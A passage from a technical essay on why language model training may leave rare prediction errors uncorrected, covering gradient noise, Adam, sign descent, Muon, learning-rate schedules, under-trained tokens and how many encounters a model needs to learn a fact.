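The noise scale is not a precise constant. In the experiments by Aach and colleagues, varying the learning rate alone changed it by nearly a factor of ten. Merrill and colleagues found that in two larger models it was several orders of magnitude below the largest batch size that trained equally well, so they advise against using it to choose batch sizes. A lower noise scale would not make up for the small size of the rare gradient, though, because it would mean a larger average gradient for the same noise, and the rare contribution would be an even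 smaller fraction of that average.

Comparing lengths exaggerates the problem in another way. The noise is spread over millions or billions of parameters, and only the part that falls along the change that would correct the proxy can hide the signal. Let s be the push that one encounter gives in that direction, and σ the typical random push from an ordinary token in the same direction. Over N tokens the encounters add up to εNs. Random pushes partly cancel, so they grow only to about σ√N, and the ratio of signal to noise is

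ε√N × s/σ.

For 10¹³ tokens, √N is about 3.2 million. At a share of 10⁻⁶, the signal exceeds the noise even if an encounter's gradient is no larger than an ordinary token's. At 10⁻⁹, the encounter's gradient must be more than about 300 times as large, which is plausible for parameters that are active only in quotations, but not for ones that affect spelling in general. The formula gives only a rough threshold for when noise matters, because it assumes fixed gradients and independent tokens, and ignores that training reverses random drift once the drift starts to harm common predictions.

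### An experiment that separates the parts of the gradient

We don't know the true probabilities in natural text, so we can't measure these parts separately. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, avoided this problem by generating all their text about a small invented world. The world has two separate groups of 500 entities. Some sentences state one fact, such as "the mother of a is b", and others combine two without naming the entity in the middle, such as "the birthplace of the mother of a is c". The training text covers the single facts of both groups but has two-fact sentences only for the first. Zhang and Chen tested two-fact questions about the second group, which a model can answer only if it has learned to combine facts in general.

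The researchers compare the model's probabilities p_θ with two others. The training frequencies, p_train, record how often each token followed that exact context in the training text. The reference probabilities, p_ref, are the best that a predictor could do if it knew the relevant facts but treated all entities alike. If e_y stands for the observed token, with a 1 at y and 0 elsewhere, the logit gradient is

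p_θ − e_y = (p_θ − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e_y).

The first term moves the model towards the general rule. The second moves it away from that rule and towards whatever happened to be in the training text. The third is noise that averages to zero.

The loss splits in a similar way. A model that reproduces the training frequencies exactly still has an average loss of 0.52 nats per predicted token, which is entropy. A model that follows the general rule instead has a loss 0.17 nats higher. Much of this difference comes from contexts that the model rarely sees. After the words that point to the middle entity in a two-fact sentence, any of its ten relations could follow, but the training text typically contains about two of them. If two different relations occur once each, the training frequencies give each a probability of 1/2, whereas the rule gives 1/10. A model can lower its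 loss by 1.61 nats on each of these two tokens only by memorising which relations occurred.

Zhang and Chen then removed the terms one at a time by changing what the model had to predict at the unpredictable positions. The model was a small transformer that runs its layers twice and passes its guess at the middle entity to the second run. The accuracies on questions about the second group, averaged over six runs, were:

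| Target at the unpredictable positions | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The observed token (ordinary training) | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Training frequencies (removes the noise) | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Reference probabilities (also removes the pull towards training frequencies) | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| None; training scores only the final answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Removing the noise helped, but accuracy still fell late in training even when every target followed the general rule. With those targets, the decline came from training the model to predict the second relation in the two-fact sentences. When the researchers stopped scoring that prediction, the model kept an accuracy of 0.99. With ordinary targets, the same change was not enough, and accuracy ended at 0.61. Throughout the decline, the model could still recall the individual facts, but it lost the ability to use the second one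 in a combined question.

So competition from common predictions can do more damage than noise, even when those predictions are correct. But two-fact questions about the second group never occur in training, so no gradient directly preserves the ability to answer them. The experiment doesn't show whether a few such sentences in the training text would have stopped the decline. It also used tiny models and a single sentence pattern, and Zhang and Chen don't know how the second relation interferes.

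### What a model learns from one encounter

The expected gradient is calculated from the true probabilities, but in practice the model learns from the tokens that occur. If a context appears once, the observed token has a training frequency of 1, so the gradient there reaches zero only when the model also gives that token a probability of 1. For the quoted email, training on one exact copy pushes the probability of "cancle" towards 1, past the true value of 0.95.

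A single encounter can also strengthen the proxy. This happens if the one customer who retyped the sentence corrected the mistake, which has a 4% chance. If the true probabilities were 0.6 for the copied mistake and 0.4 for the correction, the chance would be 40%. A proxy whose divergence set comes up only once in a training run may therefore end the run stronger than it began.

With 10,000 encounters such accidents average out, but only if the model treats the encounters as examples of one thing. Almost every email's exact context occurs only once, so a model could memorise each email as a separate exception to the proxy. When training goes through its text only once, memorising an email doesn't reduce later loss, because the same email doesn't come back. The model predicts later emails better by learning the rule they share, that exact quotations keep their mistakes. This rule has less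 of an advantage over memorisation when text is repeated or duplicated.

### What a low average loss guarantees

Because the KL divergence is never negative, a low excess loss limits how much a model can get wrong in total. If the excess loss is 0.01 nats per token, at most one token in a thousand can have a context where the model's KL divergence from the true distribution is 10 nats or more. That still allows errors of this size on a share of tokens a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. The limit is also hard to apply because, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle*, the KL divergence depends on the true probabilities, so in general nobody can calculate it from the data.

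Cao and Vempala prove a more ambitious guarantee for recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time. It covers any test of limited size that takes a passage and the k tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on real ones, averaged over all positions and all passages from the training text. If training finds the network with the lowest possible loss for its size, then for most choices of network size, no test within the size limit has an advantage above a chosen tolerance.

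The proof uses a test with advantage α to build a slightly larger network that makes the continuations the test flags less likely, which lowers the loss by at least α²/4k. If a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists. The result doesn't require the training process to find the test.

A rare divergence can go uncorrected because the theorem limits a test's advantage averaged over all text. Suppose a test outputs 1 when the next token corrects a mistake in a quotation. In the garbled email, it outputs 1 for 98.9% of the proxy's continuations and 4% of the real ones. If such inputs make up 10⁻⁹ of all text, the test's average advantage is less than 10⁻⁹. The theorem rules out the divergence only if the tolerance is smaller than that advantage, and the permitted size of the network grows with the inverse fourth power of the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance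 from 0.1 to 10⁻⁹ multiplies that size by 10³².

That number is enormous because the theorem is so general, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the proxy is safe. For an advantage of 10⁻⁹ and a single token, the theorem guarantees a loss reduction of just 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ nats, because it must also cover faint differences spread evenly over all text. Correcting this proxy would reduce the loss by 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ nats, over ten billion times as much. The lowest-loss model, which the theorem describes, might well correct the proxy, but gradient descent may not find that model.

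The KL divergence is the average, over responses in the data, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's true probability and the probability the model gives it. Chen and colleagues propose measuring how often this ratio exceeds a given size, which they call the coverage profile. Coverage matters when developers draw many answers from a model and keep the best, because a good answer has to be likely enough to appear among them. In a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The loss can therefore fall while the model gives far too little probability to a growing share of responses.

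The average can also overstate a rare error. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that must estimate the small probability p of an event from n examples. If n is no more than about 1/p, the event has a fair chance of never occurring in the data. The best-fitting model then gives it a probability of zero, so the model's KL divergence is infinite even though it is wrong about only a fraction p of cases. Similarly, the run in the last row of the table above has a 37% chance of never encountering the divergence, but a softmax with finite logits can't give a probability of exactly zero.

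Coverage, which counts all failures equally however severe they are, would not expose a rare proxy either. In the email, the best predictor gives "cancle" 950 times the probability that the proxy does, so the exact copies would count as failures at any threshold up to 950. But they would still make up only about one token in a billion.

Chen and colleagues also analyse training a simple kind of language model with plain gradient descent in one pass through the data, and they find that some prompts can slow learning on others. Prompts with large gradients make training unstable unless the steps are small. With steps that small, the model learns very slowly from prompts with weak gradients, and it may give good responses to them far too little probability for a long time.

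## Does a small gradient mean slow correction?

With plain gradient descent, a small expected gradient means slow correction. But most language model training uses other optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes), and some of these can correct a rare error almost as fast as a common one. Whether they would correct a proxy that quickly depends on which parameters the proxy uses and what else those parameters do.

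### A rare error under gradient descent

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, isolate the effect of rarity in a toy problem. Each kind of error has its own parameter w, whose best value is zero, and costs ½w² whenever it occurs. If it occurs on a fraction π of the training text, its average loss is π × ½w² and its gradient is πw. Each step of gradient descent therefore multiplies w by 1 − ηπ, where η is the step size, or learning rate. After t steps,

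w(t) = (1 − ηπ)ᵗ × w(0).

With η = 1, gradient descent would remove an error that affected every token in a single step. For rarer errors, a run of 10¹³ tokens in 2.5 million steps gives these results:

| Frequency π | Encounters in the run | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | 92% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 | 0.25% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 0.000025% |

At a frequency of 10⁻⁹, halving the error would take about 690 million steps, or nearly 280 such runs. A larger η speeds this up, but training becomes unstable when η is much larger than 1/π for the most common error. If that error affected 5% of tokens, η could be about 20, and the run would remove about 5% of the rare error.

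Ten thousand encounters with the rare inputs remove only about 0.25% of the error. Each encounter shares its batch with about 4 million other tokens. Averaging divides its gradient by 4 million, so each encounter removes one four-millionth of the error.

Sign descent avoids this problem in the toy example. It uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount η, so π doesn't affect its speed. Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar contrast for cross-entropy loss in a simple classification problem where each class has its own input. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on a class falls in proportion to 1/(πt), so a class that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at the same rate for every class. However, if sign descent uses a fixed step, a parameter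 that comes within one step of its best value jumps back and forth across it without converging.

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it. It assumes Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. How fast gradient descent learns what follows a word depends on how often that word occurs. The result therefore concerns rare contexts, which are closer than rare next tokens to the inputs on which a proxy differs from next-token prediction.

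The number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a low loss grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. With a well-chosen step size, sign descent needs a number of steps that grows only with the square root of vocabulary size, so it is roughly 100 times faster for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. This advantage disappears if word frequencies fall much more steeply than in Zipf's law, because rare words then contribute so little to the average loss that gradient descent can lower it quickly without learning them.

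### Experiments with rare classes

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in batches of about 524,000 tokens. They sorted the vocabulary by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the tokens to predict. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, made progress on all of them. After 15,000 steps of gradient descent, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than at the start.

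The researchers also added rare classes to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that gradient descent and Adam both normally learn easily. They kept about 5,000 images of each digit and made 10,240 new classes of five images each by copying existing images and adding a small barcode in one corner. Half of the images then belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. When trained on the new images alone, both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the images were not hard to learn in themselves.

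In the MNIST experiment, gradient descent failed on the rare classes because each had little weight in the average. Infrequent exposure can't be the cause, since every step used the whole data set, including all five images of each rare class. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss did help gradient descent in some of the experiments. Each rare class makes up about one image in 20,000, which is still far more common than the divergences considered here.

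Models don't always learn rare classes more slowly. In a linear classifier with random inputs, the slowdown on rare classes disappeared when the inputs were nearly orthogonal, meaning that a change to fit one input hardly affected the output for any other. The classifier then learned each example separately, so a common class no longer benefited from having many examples. This exception is unlikely to help correct a proxy, because the model has to learn something from each garbled email that also applies to the next one.

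Later experiments suggest that large batches are part of the reason gradient descent does worse than Adam on rare tokens. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. With about 524,000 tokens in each batch, gradient descent did worse than Adam on tokens of every frequency, and the gap was largest for the rarest. With about 33,000 tokens in each batch, it nearly matched Adam and no longer did especially badly on rare tokens. In longer runs with batches of about 16,000 tokens, it outperformed Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

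The toy formula fits this pattern. With the same η, a run of 10¹³ tokens would remove about 46% of an error with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ if each batch had 16,384 tokens, compared with 0.25% if each had 4 million. But the smaller batches would require about 610 million sequential steps, and developers use large batches because hardware can process the tokens in a batch at the same time.

Adam's lower overall loss doesn't by itself show that it handles rare events better. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports that Adam also beats gradient descent on human DNA sequences, regardless of how large or uneven the vocabulary is, and on predicting molecular properties, a task with no classes. The separate results for common and rare classes are therefore better evidence of how Adam handles rare events than the average loss is.

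### How Adam treats an isolated gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. One, m, averages its recent gradients, and the other, v, averages their squares. When a new gradient g arrives, Adam makes three updates:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η × m / (√v + δ)

The constants β₁ and β₂, commonly 0.9 and 0.95, determine how long past gradients influence the averages. The stability constant δ, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects m and v for starting at zero, but this correction becomes negligible after the early steps.

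Suppose that late in training a parameter has had no gradient for a long time, so m and v are both practically zero. Then a batch with one encounter gives it a gradient g.

1. The average m becomes 0.1g, and v becomes 0.05g², so √v is about 0.22g. Adam moves the parameter by 0.1/0.22, or about 0.45 learning rates.
2. In the next batch, the gradient is zero again, but the averages are not. The first falls by 10% and √v by only about 2.5%, so the parameter moves by another 0.41 learning rates in the same direction.
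3. Each later move is about 92% as long as the one before. Together, all the moves add up to about 5.8 learning rates.

The size of g cancels out, so a gradient a million times smaller would move the parameter just as far, as long as √v remained well above δ. Ten thousand encounters could then move it by up to 58,000 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 17, while weights in a transformer often start at around 0.02. In practice, the model would correct the error long before the parameter moved that far, and the gradient would fade.

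Adam's stability constant, δ, limits this help when batches are large. If an encounter gives the parameter a gradient of 1, averaging over 4 million tokens reduces it to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the total movement falls from 5.8 to about 4.7 learning rates. If the encounter's gradient is 0.01 instead, the total movement is only about 0.24 learning rates. When the averaged gradient is below δ, Adam behaves like gradient descent, so a smaller gradient again means a smaller correction.

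### Small gradients in the other direction

Few parameters get as little gradient as the one in this example. Even the output weights of a rare token get a small gradient that lowers the token's probability whenever another token comes next. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* shows how Adam can amplify these small gradients. Right after the token occurs, √v is large, so Adam shrinks the update that raises the token's probability. During the long gap that follows, √v decays, so Adam enlarges the small updates that lower it.

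For example, suppose a parameter gets one upward gradient every 250 steps and a downward gradient 1/249 as large at each of the steps in between. These gradients sum to zero, so gradient descent would leave the parameter roughly where it is. With β₂ = 0.95, a version of Adam without the running average m moves it up by about 4.5 learning rates on the step with the upward gradient, then down by about 120 over the next 249 steps. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks both moves in proportion.

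In a test with a small language model and artificial text, Adam with β₂ = 0.95 typically gave rare tokens only about 7% of the probability implied by their frequency in the training data. With β₂ = 0.999, which makes v decay more slowly, the figure was about 94%. Nobody has measured this effect in a large model, where the stability constant may weaken it. At β₂ = 0.95, the effect is strongest for tokens that go unseen for many more than 20 steps. In large-scale pre-training, only extremely rare tokens are absent that long, but divergences that occur once in 250 batches are also rare enough to meet this condition.

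A proxy could benefit in the same way if, as in the earlier example, learning to copy mistakes makes predictions on edited prose slightly worse. Adam could then turn the small gradients from edited prose into updates away from copying that are much larger than the updates towards it. This requires the gradients from edited prose to be fairly steady. If the gradients from common text are mostly random noise, √v stays nearly constant, and both the imbalance and the extra help for rare gradients disappear.

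### From rare tokens to rare divergences

Adam rescales gradients separately for each parameter, regardless of which inputs they came from. This works well for rare tokens because each token has its own row of weights in the last layer, and usually another in the first, and the token's own occurrences strongly affect those weights. Kunstner notes in *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law* that the imbalance between common and rare words therefore lines up with the rows and columns of these layers. He leaves open how this extends to the layers in between.

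*What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?* (Milligan, 2025) gives evidence that the alignment matters. Rotating the parameters, so that each new parameter is a mixture of the old ones, makes no difference to gradient descent, but it can greatly improve or ruin Adam's performance, depending on the rotation. If a rare error is spread over many parameters that are also used for common text, Adam can't treat it separately.

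Most of the proxy that predicts a competent writer is probably spread out in this way. The output weights for "form" and the attention weights that copy from quotations are also used in predicting plenty of ordinary text. Adam could quickly adjust the output weights for "cancle", but that would only add one exception to the proxy.

An encounter moves a parameter less when more tokens share that parameter. For a rough estimate, suppose that every token affecting a parameter gives it a random gradient about as large as the encounter's. If all 4 million tokens in a batch affect the parameter, their combined noise is about 2,000 times (the square root of 4 million) as large as the encounter's gradient. Adam divides by this noise, so the encounter moves the parameter by about 1/2,000 of a learning rate. If only quotations affect the parameter, and they make up one token in 10,000, the noise is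 only about 20 times as large as the encounter's gradient, so the encounter moves the parameter by about 1/20 of a learning rate.

For a share of 10⁻⁹ in the same ten-trillion-token run, the results in learning rates are:

| Text that affects the parameter | Movement per encounter | Movement from 10,000 encounters | Random drift over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The divergence set only | 5.8 | 58,000 | None |
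| Quotations only | 0.05 | 500 | 1,600 |
| All text | 0.0005 | 5 | 1,600 |

These figures assume a constant learning rate and ignore the stability constant. They also ignore that training on common text reverses drift that harms predictions on that text. By these figures, Adam's advantage is about 10,000 times smaller for a parameter that all text affects than for one that only the divergence set affects. A parameter used only for quotations lies in between, and a gradient a few times larger than an ordinary token's would exceed its drift.

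Sign descent loses its advantage in the same way. When random noise from the batch is much larger than the expected gradient, a formula used by Srećković and colleagues gives an average movement per step of about 0.8 × √B × g/σ learning rates, where B is the number of tokens in a batch, g is the expected gradient and σ is the typical noise from one token. The size of the gradient matters again because a tiny gradient only slightly changes the chance that the sign is positive or negative. For the parameter in the last row of the table, 10,000 encounters would produce a total movement of about four learning rates, nearly the same as with Adam.

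The rare-gradient argument is wrong if it assumes that a small gradient is enough to make correction slow. The argument is much stronger for a proxy that uses heavily shared weights. Research on rare tokens doesn't establish which case applies to a given proxy, because it mostly measures parameters that belong to particular tokens.

### Muon and rare facts

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the matrix's averaged gradient into independent patterns of change, called singular directions, and rescales them all to the same strength. A pattern from rare text can therefore change the weights as much as one from common text, even if both involve the same individual weights. Muon could therefore in principle help where Adam fails because rare and common text share weights.

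*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent, Adam and Muon by training a model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model then answered questions about details such as their birthdays and employers. All three methods reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On those who appeared least often, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did better than Adam.

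Most of the benefit came from using Muon on the feed-forward layers and on the attention weights that determine what information moves between positions. Other research suggests that these parts of a transformer store facts. On ordinary web text, the validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 when Adam trained the whole model and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for those parts gave 3.59, while using it only for the attention weights that determine which positions to read from gave 3.89. Standard versions of Muon still use Adam for the token weights in the first and last layers.

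Wang and colleagues also analyze a single layer that stores facts, representing each fact by a list of numbers and simplifying Adam to sign descent. They prove that one step of sign descent can learn common and rare facts equally well if different facts use separate positions in the list. If the facts overlap in the same positions, one step can learn some facts almost perfectly while the probability of the right answer for others stays close to zero. Muon learns the facts evenly in both cases.

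The proof assumes that every step uses the exact gradient from all the facts, and that the layer has a separate direction for each fact. Real batches are less favourable because a matrix with a few thousand rows and columns has only a few thousand singular directions, and 4 million tokens of unpredictable text probably supply some gradient in all of them. Muon strengthens the weak directions whether they come from rare evidence or noise, so it would greatly strengthen the gradient from a single garbled email only if its pattern stood out from the rest.

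Tests on images also use far milder imbalances. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) describes classifiers trained on small photographs, with 5,000 images in each of half the classes and 250 in each of the rest. Muon was more accurate on the rarer classes, especially early in training. Its lead grew with the imbalance on this data set, but not in the same way on a similar one with 100 classes. Neither result shows how Muon would handle an error that affects one token in a billion.

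### Gradient clipping and learning-rate decay

Training programs often clip gradients to prevent sudden large updates. Usually, if the gradient of a whole batch is longer than a threshold, such as 1.0, the program shrinks all of it by the same factor. A rare encounter in a large batch will almost never trigger clipping. In the earlier example, averaging over 4 million tokens shrinks a last-layer gradient of length 71 to less than 0.00002. If other tokens trigger clipping, the encounter's gradient shrinks by the same factor as theirs, so its share of the update stays the same. For an isolated parameter under Adam, clipping makes no difference as long as √v stays well above the stability constant.

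Clipping the largest entries in the running average of gradients can, in principle, let small entries contribute more to each update relative to large ones. Srećković and colleagues capped the largest 10% of entries, which narrowed the gap between gradient descent and Adam with large batches but didn't close it. Clipping would do little to speed up the correction of a rare error in shared weights, because the error's gradient is a small part of an entry that mostly reflects common text.

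Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero over a training run, so the same encounter with a rare input moves the parameters less if it comes late. If the rate falls linearly to zero and the encounters are evenly spread, their total effect is half what it would be if the rate stayed at its peak. In the toy problem, gradient descent would then remove about 0.125% of the rare error instead of 0.25%.

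Timing matters more if the encounters are clustered. Many runs use a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. If it ends at zero, the rate is below 1% of its peak throughout the last 5% of the run. Garbled quotations that appeared only then would have little effect, even with Adam and an isolated parameter. But a lower rate also reduces random drift and lets sign descent settle, so noise is less likely to swamp small corrections that training has already made.

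Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a common weight decay setting of 0.1, a weight loses 0.003% of its value per step. An isolated parameter with one encounter every 250 steps would lose about 0.75% of its value between encounters and gain about 0.0018 from each, so it could grow to around 0.23. But if encounters were 27,000 steps apart, as in the example with eight encounters in the Metis-1.6 run, more than half of each correction would be gone before the next, and the parameter would never get much above 0.003.

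## How often must something appear in the training text before a model learns it?

In one experiment with web text, a fact usually had to appear between ten and a hundred times before a small language model could recall it. A single appearance tends to have a measurable effect on the model, but not enough for it to answer correctly. Most of the evidence concerns facts and vocabulary items, because researchers can count how often those appear in a training text. A general rule, such as that exact quotations keep the original's mistakes, could need more examples or fewer, since each quotation containing a mistake is a different example of the rule.

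### Tokens that training almost never meets

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever occur in its training text, so they show what the model does with an input it has had almost no chance to learn. Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from a separate, smaller collection of text. A string that is frequent there, such as a forum user's name, can get its own token and then barely appear in the training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls such tokens under-trained and gives a method for finding them.

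Most models store an input vector and an output vector for each token, in the first and last layers. If a token never appears in training, its input vector gets no gradient, and weight decay, where it applies, shrinks the vector towards zero. A very short input vector therefore suggests that the model hasn't learned the token. The output vectors of absent tokens all receive nearly the same update whenever another token comes next, so they end up pointing in similar directions. For models that use one vector for both purposes, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused and look for other tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction.

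They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. The developers of OLMo, an open language model, publish its training data, which allowed a direct check. The vectors tracked how often each token occurred across ten orders of magnitude, and testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, only slightly more than testing the top 2% did. Results for seven models were:

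| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Usually between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary is under-trained. Much of the variation comes from differences between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary with different training text and has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from its training text, and only ten of its tokens are under-trained. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary with different training text and has 178 under-trained tokens.

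Models often can't repeat these tokens. OpenAI models older than GPT-4o either produced something else and then couldn't distinguish it from the original, or got stuck repeating themselves. A token in GPT-4o's newer vocabulary appeared to make the model end its reply.

Under-trained tokens are a clear case of missing gradient because the failure has a known location, an input vector that training has barely changed. They are a less clear model of a proxy, because an untrained vector gives the rest of the network a meaningless input and the output is often nonsense. In the quoted email, "form" is a well-trained token in an unusual place, so a model that follows the proxy makes a fluent and confident mistake. Under-trained tokens show that a model learns nothing useful about an input that never appears in training, but they don't show that a working rule would persist after a few corrections.

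Newer ways of building vocabularies produce fewer under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) filled the last 10% of a vocabulary with multi-word phrases instead of increasingly rare word fragments, and a one-billion-parameter model trained with it had far fewer tokens that resembled unused ones. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) found that, when adding Estonian to an existing model, continuing the original vocabulary-building procedure left fewer under-trained Estonian tokens than a naive extension. *From Where Words Come* (2026) traces 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for code, to variable names and their parts, and recommends limiting the influence of large code repositories. Land and Bartolo had already traced some of that model's strangest tokens to single files. Under-trained tokens still occur, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair for finished models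 that splits the affected text into different tokens, which avoids the untrained vectors but doesn't train them.

### What a single encounter changes

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured how training on a document once affects OLMo 2. It used 4,832 pairs of documents absent from the model's earlier training data, added one document from each pair to training once, and held out the other. The log probability of the added documents rose by 0.022 nats per token more than that of the held-out documents, and the added document gained more in 85% of pairs.

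An increase of 0.022 nats multiplies a token's probability by about 1.02. To correct the proxy in the quoted email, training has to raise the probability of "cancle" from 0.001 to 0.95, which is 6.9 nats, or about 310 such increases. This estimate is only accurate to an order of magnitude. It may be too high because the average includes many tokens that the model already predicted well, and a confident error produces a much larger gradient than those do. It may also be too low, since part of what the model learns from each email applies only to that email's wording.

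Small changes in probability rarely show up in what a model writes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports attempts to recover email addresses from models whose training data included the Enron collection of company emails. The attempts recovered 3 of 1,806 addresses that appeared once and 1,191 of 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. The recovery rate hardly changed up to 13 appearances and then rose steeply. Many of the frequent addresses were in signatures, which mail software copies into every quoted reply.

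There may be no single encounter at which a model learns something. According to *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a model can answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly after more data, so it is better to treat accuracy as a function of the number of encounters than to look for the moment it learns the answer.

### How many encounters a fact needs

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

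People given the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but changed little on those that had lost only a few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

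These document counts overstate how often the fact appeared in the training text. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten relevant documents may therefore state the fact clearly only three or four times.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled exactly how often each fact appeared in the training text. They invented 20,000 people, each with six facts such as an employer and a birth city, and inserted short biographies of them into educational web text. Some people appeared once and others 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 times, in a training text of a billion tokens. The model, with about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. The share of facts it recalled rose from 20% to 80% as the number of appearances increased from roughly 10 to 100.

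Ten to a hundred encounters in a billion tokens is a share of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, if we count one predicted token per statement of the fact. In a run of ten trillion tokens, that share would mean 100,000 to a million encounters, while ten to a hundred encounters would be a share of only 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹. The number of encounters a large run needs therefore differs by a factor of 10,000 depending on whether it must match the count or the share, so the figures from a small experiment don't transfer directly. The experiment also used small batches of about 33,000 tokens, which dilute each encounter much less than a batch of 4 million does.

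The number of encounters a model needs to learn a fact also depends on the rest of the training text. When Lu and Zhang trained a model on biographies alone, at the end of training it seems to have been improving fastest on facts it had encountered two to four times. Competition from web text probably accounts for some of the extra encounters needed when web text is included, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways, including their vocabularies.

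Their main experiment compared training in a 4-bit number format with training in a 16-bit one. With the 4-bit format, the model trained on biographies needed 1.32 times as many encounters to recall the same share of facts, yet its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher. On web text, the factor was 1.52 and the loss was 2% higher. The loss understates the damage because it weights each fact by its frequency. In the biographies-only models, the 4-bit format added 0.32 nats to the loss on facts when every fact was weighted equally, but 0.04 nats when facts were weighted by frequency, as in the training loss. Half of the tokens that stated facts were about people who appeared 256 times, and both models could already recall those facts.

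Size can partly make up for rarity. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 references to scholarly work and found that the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve:

recall ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log P + c log F))),

where P is the number of parameters, F is how much the training data contain on the topic, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family. On a curve of this kind, ten times the frequency adds the same amount inside the exponent wherever a topic starts, but it changes recall very little when the topic is so rare that the curve is still flat.

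In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters to do well on rare facts. That extrapolation went far beyond the models of the time, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Recall has continued to depend on frequency, however. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe failures on rare knowledge as persistent after years of scaling. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency already predicted recall in early training checkpoints of OLMo.

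### Forgetting between encounters

The effect of each encounter with a passage fades as the model trains on other text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about fictional people and events. They presented some passages ten times, once every 100 steps, and others only once. The probability of the correct words jumped after each encounter, then fell until the next. Knowledge accumulated when the increases in probability were larger than the decreases between encounters.

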